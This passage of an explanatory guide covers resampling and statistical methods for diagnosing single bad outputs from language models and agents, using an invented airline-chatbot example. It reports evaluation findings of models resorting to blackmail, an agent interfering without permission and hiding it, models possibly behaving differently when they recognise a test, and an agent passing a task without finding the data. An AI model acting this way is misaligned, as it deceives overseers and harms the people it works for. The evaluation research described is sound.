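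Resampled and handwritten sentences differed less in their immediate effect on the model's plan. In the blackmail scenario, 67.4% of resampled sentences and 64.7% of handwritten ones changed the plan in the text that followed. In mathematics, the order reversed, and the model ignored resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Inserting text can therefore be a fair test in some tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used this method on three open models, with 100 answers per query in each condition.

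### Repeated runs of software agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per configuration on 500 software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. With one set of tools, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. Over five runs, it would solve 15.5% of them every time, 37.4% only sometimes, and 47.1% never. With another set of tools, the same model solved 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, so testing it only at temperature zero would have exaggerated its usual failure rate.

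Repeated runs of the same task diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. But any change of wording counts as a difference, so these figures don't show that the first few tokens decide the outcome.

In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the different outcomes to this early split. Two runs can't establish this, because either could have gone the other way later. To test it, an evaluator would need many continuations from each version of token 94. *Counterfactual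 Rollout Replay* (2026), which restarts coding agents from chosen steps for training, also warns against drawing conclusions from one pair of continuations.

A web agent's runs can also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) made an agent's first action unavailable and compared the new run with the original. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs.

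Longer runs also tend to have less consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question and split each question's samples at the median length. Inconsistency made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. Length may not be the cause, since a wrong turn can make a run longer. The finding doesn't contradict Althoubi's result that reasoning concentrates wrong answers, which came from turning reasoning on and off rather than comparing longer and shorter answers.

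Agent runs are slow, so evaluators often do only a few. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software with three runs per task. On an expense claim, one model scored 0.10 out of 1 every time, and the paper presents this as a sign of a deterministic failure. But a model that fails three times out of three could have a true failure rate as low as 37%.

### Misbehaviour rates from a developer's tests

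In Anthropic's 2025 report, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of 100 samples, DeepSeek-R1 in 79% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Macar and colleagues studied versions of the last two models with an adapted prompt. A single chain of reasoning that ends in blackmail could look much the same from either model, even though blackmail was the usual outcome for DeepSeek-R1 and uncommon for Qwen3-235B.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) tested newer models in a scenario where an AI lab's coding agent objects to an experiment. Each model was run 20 times, and GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. The 95% interval for hidden interference is about 34% to 74%, so the behaviour clearly recurs, but it may or may not be what the model does most often. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference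 once, and the other ten models never did. For any one of those ten, a true rate of up to 14% would still fit the result.

Another model, the auditor, played out the scenario in each run, and its replies could vary too, so these rates are not quite behaviour probabilities for a fixed prompt.

These rates are also poor estimates of how often agents misbehave in use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had adapted the scenario to it. In the 2025 scenarios, Anthropic closed off the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal. Models may also act differently if they recognise a test. The possibility of a test came up in 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs, though the model hid its interference about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others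 (4 of 8).

### What limits resampling of agents

To resume an agent's run partway through, evaluators must restore its environment as well as its text. If the agent deleted a file at step 12, they have to put the file back before continuing from step 10. Evaluators can save copies of a test server, but they can't reset a live website, where prices, search results or pages may have changed. They can replay the website's stored responses, but only until the agent makes a request that the original run didn't make. Bjarnason and colleagues note that tools and timing can also vary between runs, so some of the measured variation may not come from the model.

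Resampling from the middle of a chain of reasoning also requires the full text and a way to make the model continue it. Macar and colleagues used open models, which allow both. If a service hides the reasoning or doesn't let users write the start of an answer, an evaluator can restart only between messages. The model then continues without some of its earlier reasoning, and its failure probability may differ from the original run's.

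Longer runs take more tokens to test. Bjarnason and colleagues' runs averaged about 426,000 tokens each. Drawing 100 continuations from every step of a 50-step run of that length would take roughly a billion tokens if the average continuation were half as long as the run. An evaluator can avoid most of this sampling by testing the middle step first and then the middle of whichever half contains the rise in probability, which narrows 50 steps to one in about six tests. This works well for a single sharp rise, as in the backup example, but can mislead if the probability climbs gradually or rises and falls several times.

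## How is a single bad output diagnosed from start to finish?

An evaluator first checks that the bad output is a real failure and saves enough detail to repeat the request exactly. They then rerun the prompt many times at the settings users get to estimate how often the failure occurs, leaving the original output out of the count. Greedy runs, a temperature sweep, grouping the outputs by meaning and rewording the prompt then help to show why the failure occurs and which repair could work.

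### Before the first rerun

The evaluator should save the full text sent to the model, including hidden instructions and earlier messages, along with the settings, the time and the model name the service returned. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, published such a record for 135,000 answers from three OpenAI models, so others can rescore the answers even after the models change.

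The time matters because the fault may be outside the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers. One affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025), and another corrupted the output of some servers. Reruns after the repairs would not have reproduced either problem.

Next, the evaluator writes down what counts as the failure. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions 3.9 points less often than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points less often when the scoring ignored surface formatting. A formatting slip is a failure if a program has to read the answer, but a person may not care.

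An agent's failure can look more repeatable when it is defined as not completing the task than when it is defined as failing in a particular way. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed tasks at temperature zero on multi-agent systems. The same kind of failure recurred at the same point in 68% of reruns, but it recurred in all three reruns in only 41% of cases. When the systems were given up to three fresh attempts, they completed the task in just 6.9% of cases.

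The judge needs checking too. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 as the judge and had it compare the same pairs of answers several times at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed between win, loss and tie on 21.2% of prompts, mostly close calls. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, only 5.6% of verdicts changed between repeats. Repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though, since 41.6% of them differed from those of the original set-up.

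If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

true rate ≈ (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a measured failure rate of 8% corrects to about 3.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections can be unstable when they are based on few hand-checked answers. For a single prompt, having a person read every flagged answer and a sample of the others is usually simpler.

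### Why the first failure doesn't count

A prompt that came to attention because it failed once will, on average, fail less often when someone reruns it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts fail 90% of the time and the other 980 fail 2% of the time. One run of each produces about 38 failures, 18 from the first group and 20 from the second. If the evaluator reruns those 38 prompts, only about 44% of the runs will fail, although the model hasn't changed. A useless repair tried on the same prompts would seem to have cut their failure rate from 100% to 44%. In general, with p as each prompt's true failure rate and both averages taken over all the prompts tested:

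expected failure rate on rerun = average of p² / average of p

The evaluator should estimate the failure rate from the reruns alone. If five reruns are all clean, including the original failure would raise the estimate from 0% to 17% (one in six). The original output still shows that the failure was possible under the conditions of that run, if the judge was right.

Comparing single answers often misled in Xu and Wu's data. They drew one answer per question from an older and a newer model, and in 175 comparisons the answer went from right to wrong. When they drew 50 answers from each model, only 87 of those 175 comparisons showed a clear decline, and eight showed a clear improvement. Selecting a run because it succeeded can mislead in the same way. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful agent runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

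A diagnosis based on greedy decoding can also be wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of Llama. Greedy answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but ten sampled answers per model showed no reliable change on 83 of them. The greedy comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

### How many reruns, and when to stop

Each rerun should start in a new conversation. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that when small coding models could see their failed program, the share of near-identical retries rose from 2–14% to 33–68%. Runs that share a hidden condition carry less information than independent runs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) calculates the number of independent runs they are equivalent to as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of runs and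 ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 runs are equivalent to between eight and nine independent ones.

The evaluator can fix the number of runs in advance or use a test that can stop early, such as Wald's sequential test, which *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts to AI agents. To choose between failure rates of 5% and 20%, for example, the evaluator keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, and each clean run adds ln(0.80/0.95), or −0.17. The evaluator accepts the higher rate if the score reaches 2.94 and the lower rate if it reaches −2.94, which keeps the risk of either mistake to about 5%. Three failures or 18 clean runs in a row at the start would end the test. On average, the test takes roughly 30 runs if the true rate is 5% and 20 runs if it is 20%, compared with about 50 for a test of fixed size.

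*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for testing whether an answer named in advance is the model's most common one. The evaluator can name the original bad answer, as long as that first output isn't among the draws.

When an evaluator tests many prompts at once, some will look worse than the rest by chance, as in the earlier example with 1,000 identical prompts. To find which of 200 prompts really fail more than 5% of the time, the evaluator can calculate a p-value for each, meaning the chance of at least as many failures as it had if its true rate were 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

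k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / 200

The evaluator then reports the k prompts with the smallest p-values. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that this limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Bhardwaj uses Holm's stricter correction, which limits the chance of any false finding.

### Three prompts that each failed once

In an invented example, an airline's chatbot runs at temperature 1 with no top-p cut. It has given one bad answer to each of three prompts. One gave the wrong weight limit for cabin bags, one promised a refund the chatbot cannot grant, and one turned into random characters halfway through. The evaluator has read all three and confirmed the failures. The table shows how many later runs failed the same way.

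| Test | Bag limit | Refund promise | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reruns at T = 1 | 43 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 greedy runs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 runs at T = 0.5 | 49 | 19 | 0 |
| 50 runs at T = 0.3 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 paraphrases, five runs each at T = 1 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 paraphrases, one greedy run each | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The wrong bag limit is a modal failure. The 95% interval for its rate is 73% to 94%, and 41 of the 43 wrong answers give the same limit of 10 kg when grouped by meaning. The temperature sweep fits the log-odds rule, which predicts about 97% at T = 0.5. Rewording the question makes no visible difference. The main remaining doubt is that the evaluator's reference may be out of date, so someone should check the airline's current rules.

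Greedy decoding always produces the refund promise, which suggests a modal failure, but the promise appears in only 8% of the reruns, with an interval of 2% to 19%. The ten greedy answers are identical, so they count as one observation of one path. That path could include three choices where the top token has a probability of 30%, 50% and 55%. Greedy decoding would pick the top token each time, but random sampling would pick all three only 8% of the time (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.55).

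The temperature sweep supports this explanation, because the failure becomes steadily more common as the temperature falls. If the failure depended on a single two-way choice, its rate would have dropped below 1% at T = 0.5. The paraphrases have about the same failure rate when sampled, but only one of their ten greedy answers makes the promise. For users, who get answers at T = 1, this is a tail failure that happens to lie on the greedy path.

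The third failure remains unexplained. After fifty clean reruns, its rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and the other tests can't lower that limit because they sample different distributions. The model may very rarely produce random characters, or a server fault may have caused them. The evaluator should compare the time of the failure with the provider's incident reports and resend the saved request. If the failure would be serious, 300 clean runs would lower the limit to about 1%.

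### From a pattern of results to a reading

Other combinations of results call for different checks. In the table, "reruns" means sampled runs of the original prompt at users' settings.

| Results | Most likely reading | Main rival | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reruns, greedy runs and paraphrases fail | Modal failure | Wrong judge or reference answer | A person checks answers without seeing the labels |
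| Few reruns fail, greedy runs are clean | Tail failure | False alarms from the judge | Read every flagged answer |
| Few reruns fail, greedy runs fail | Tail failure on the greedy path | Greedy requests differed in some other setting | Lower the temperature in steps, changing nothing else |
| Most reruns fail, greedy runs are clean | Modal failure split over several openings | Judge groups harmless answers with bad ones | Group the failures by meaning and read each group |
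| Original prompt fails, paraphrases don't | Failure tied to one wording | Paraphrases contain hints or change the question | Restore the original phrases one at a time |
| Greedy answer changes between runs | Near-tie between two tokens | Prompt or model version changed | Compare saved requests, then token probabilities where the texts split |
| Flagged answers look acceptable to a person | Wrong judge | Definition of the failure is unclear | Two people label the answers separately using the written rule |
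| No rerun fails | Very rare failure | Server fault or incomplete record of the prompt | Check incident reports, resend the saved request, draw more samples |

The wrong-judge row also applies to agents. Anthropic notes that models can find solutions that go beyond what a fixed test allows for, citing Claude Opus 4.5 on a booking task as an example.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) shows why incoherent text needs its own label in a sweep. In six of its 13 models, the share of unreadable or cut-off answers rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, while the share of readable wrong answers stayed flat or fell. On a mathematics test, the scoring program usually found a number in the incoherent text and marked the response as a wrong answer.

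### Choosing a repair

A modal failure needs a changed prompt or a retrained model. Voting over several answers would return the wrong answer, 10 kg, even more reliably than a single answer does. The airline could put its baggage rules in the chatbot's instructions, which is cheaper than retraining and easy to test. If the failure depends on one wording, the airline can fix that wording where it controls the text, but where customers write the text, the model needs training on varied phrasings.

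Voting would work for the refund promise if a program could sort the answers by meaning. A majority of five draws would make the promise only about 0.5% of the time, but would take five times as much computation. A filter may be more practical, because the airline knows exactly what the chatbot must never promise. A filter that catches 95% of the bad answers would cut their rate from 8% to 0.4%.

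A near-tie between two answers needs a repair only if one of them is bad. Making the server repeatable would give every user the same answer, but it could be the bad one. If the judge was wrong, the evaluator should correct the labels and leave the model alone. If a failure never recurs, the evaluator should draw more samples, unless the failure is too minor to justify them.

The evaluator then has to test the repair on new draws. A single clean run is weak evidence, since the refund prompt already passed 92% of the time before the repair. Trying several repairs adds another selection effect, which *ESPO* (2026) describes as a multiple-testing problem. If ten new prompts are each correct 70% of the time and the evaluator tries each on 30 examples, the best will score a little over 80% on average. The evaluator therefore needs to retest the best prompt on new examples to estimate its true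 pass rate.

An agent can also pass without doing the task properly. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. On a rerun, it gave the accepted answer of 30% but said it had relied on general weather patterns because it had not found the data. The researchers had more success replaying a failed run up to a suspicious step and adding an instruction about the problem there. This repaired 20.2% of the failures in one attempt, compared with 3.7% when they intervened at a random step without evidence about the problem.

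### Why a lower temperature can hide a failure

Lowering the temperature can make a tail failure rarer for users, but it doesn't change the model's token scores. By the log-odds rule, a 5% failure at T = 1 drops to about 0.3% at T = 0.5, which is still about 2,800 failures in a million such requests. At that rate, 50 reruns have an 87% chance of showing no failures, so the evaluator may conclude that the failure is gone. It will return to 5% if someone restores the old temperature.

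Some failures also occur at temperature zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* recorded failures in about 5.5% of a small Gemma model's answers at that setting, and more at higher temperatures. For the airline's refund prompt, a lower temperature would make the failure more common, because at T = 0.3 the chatbot makes the promise in 40 of 50 runs instead of four.
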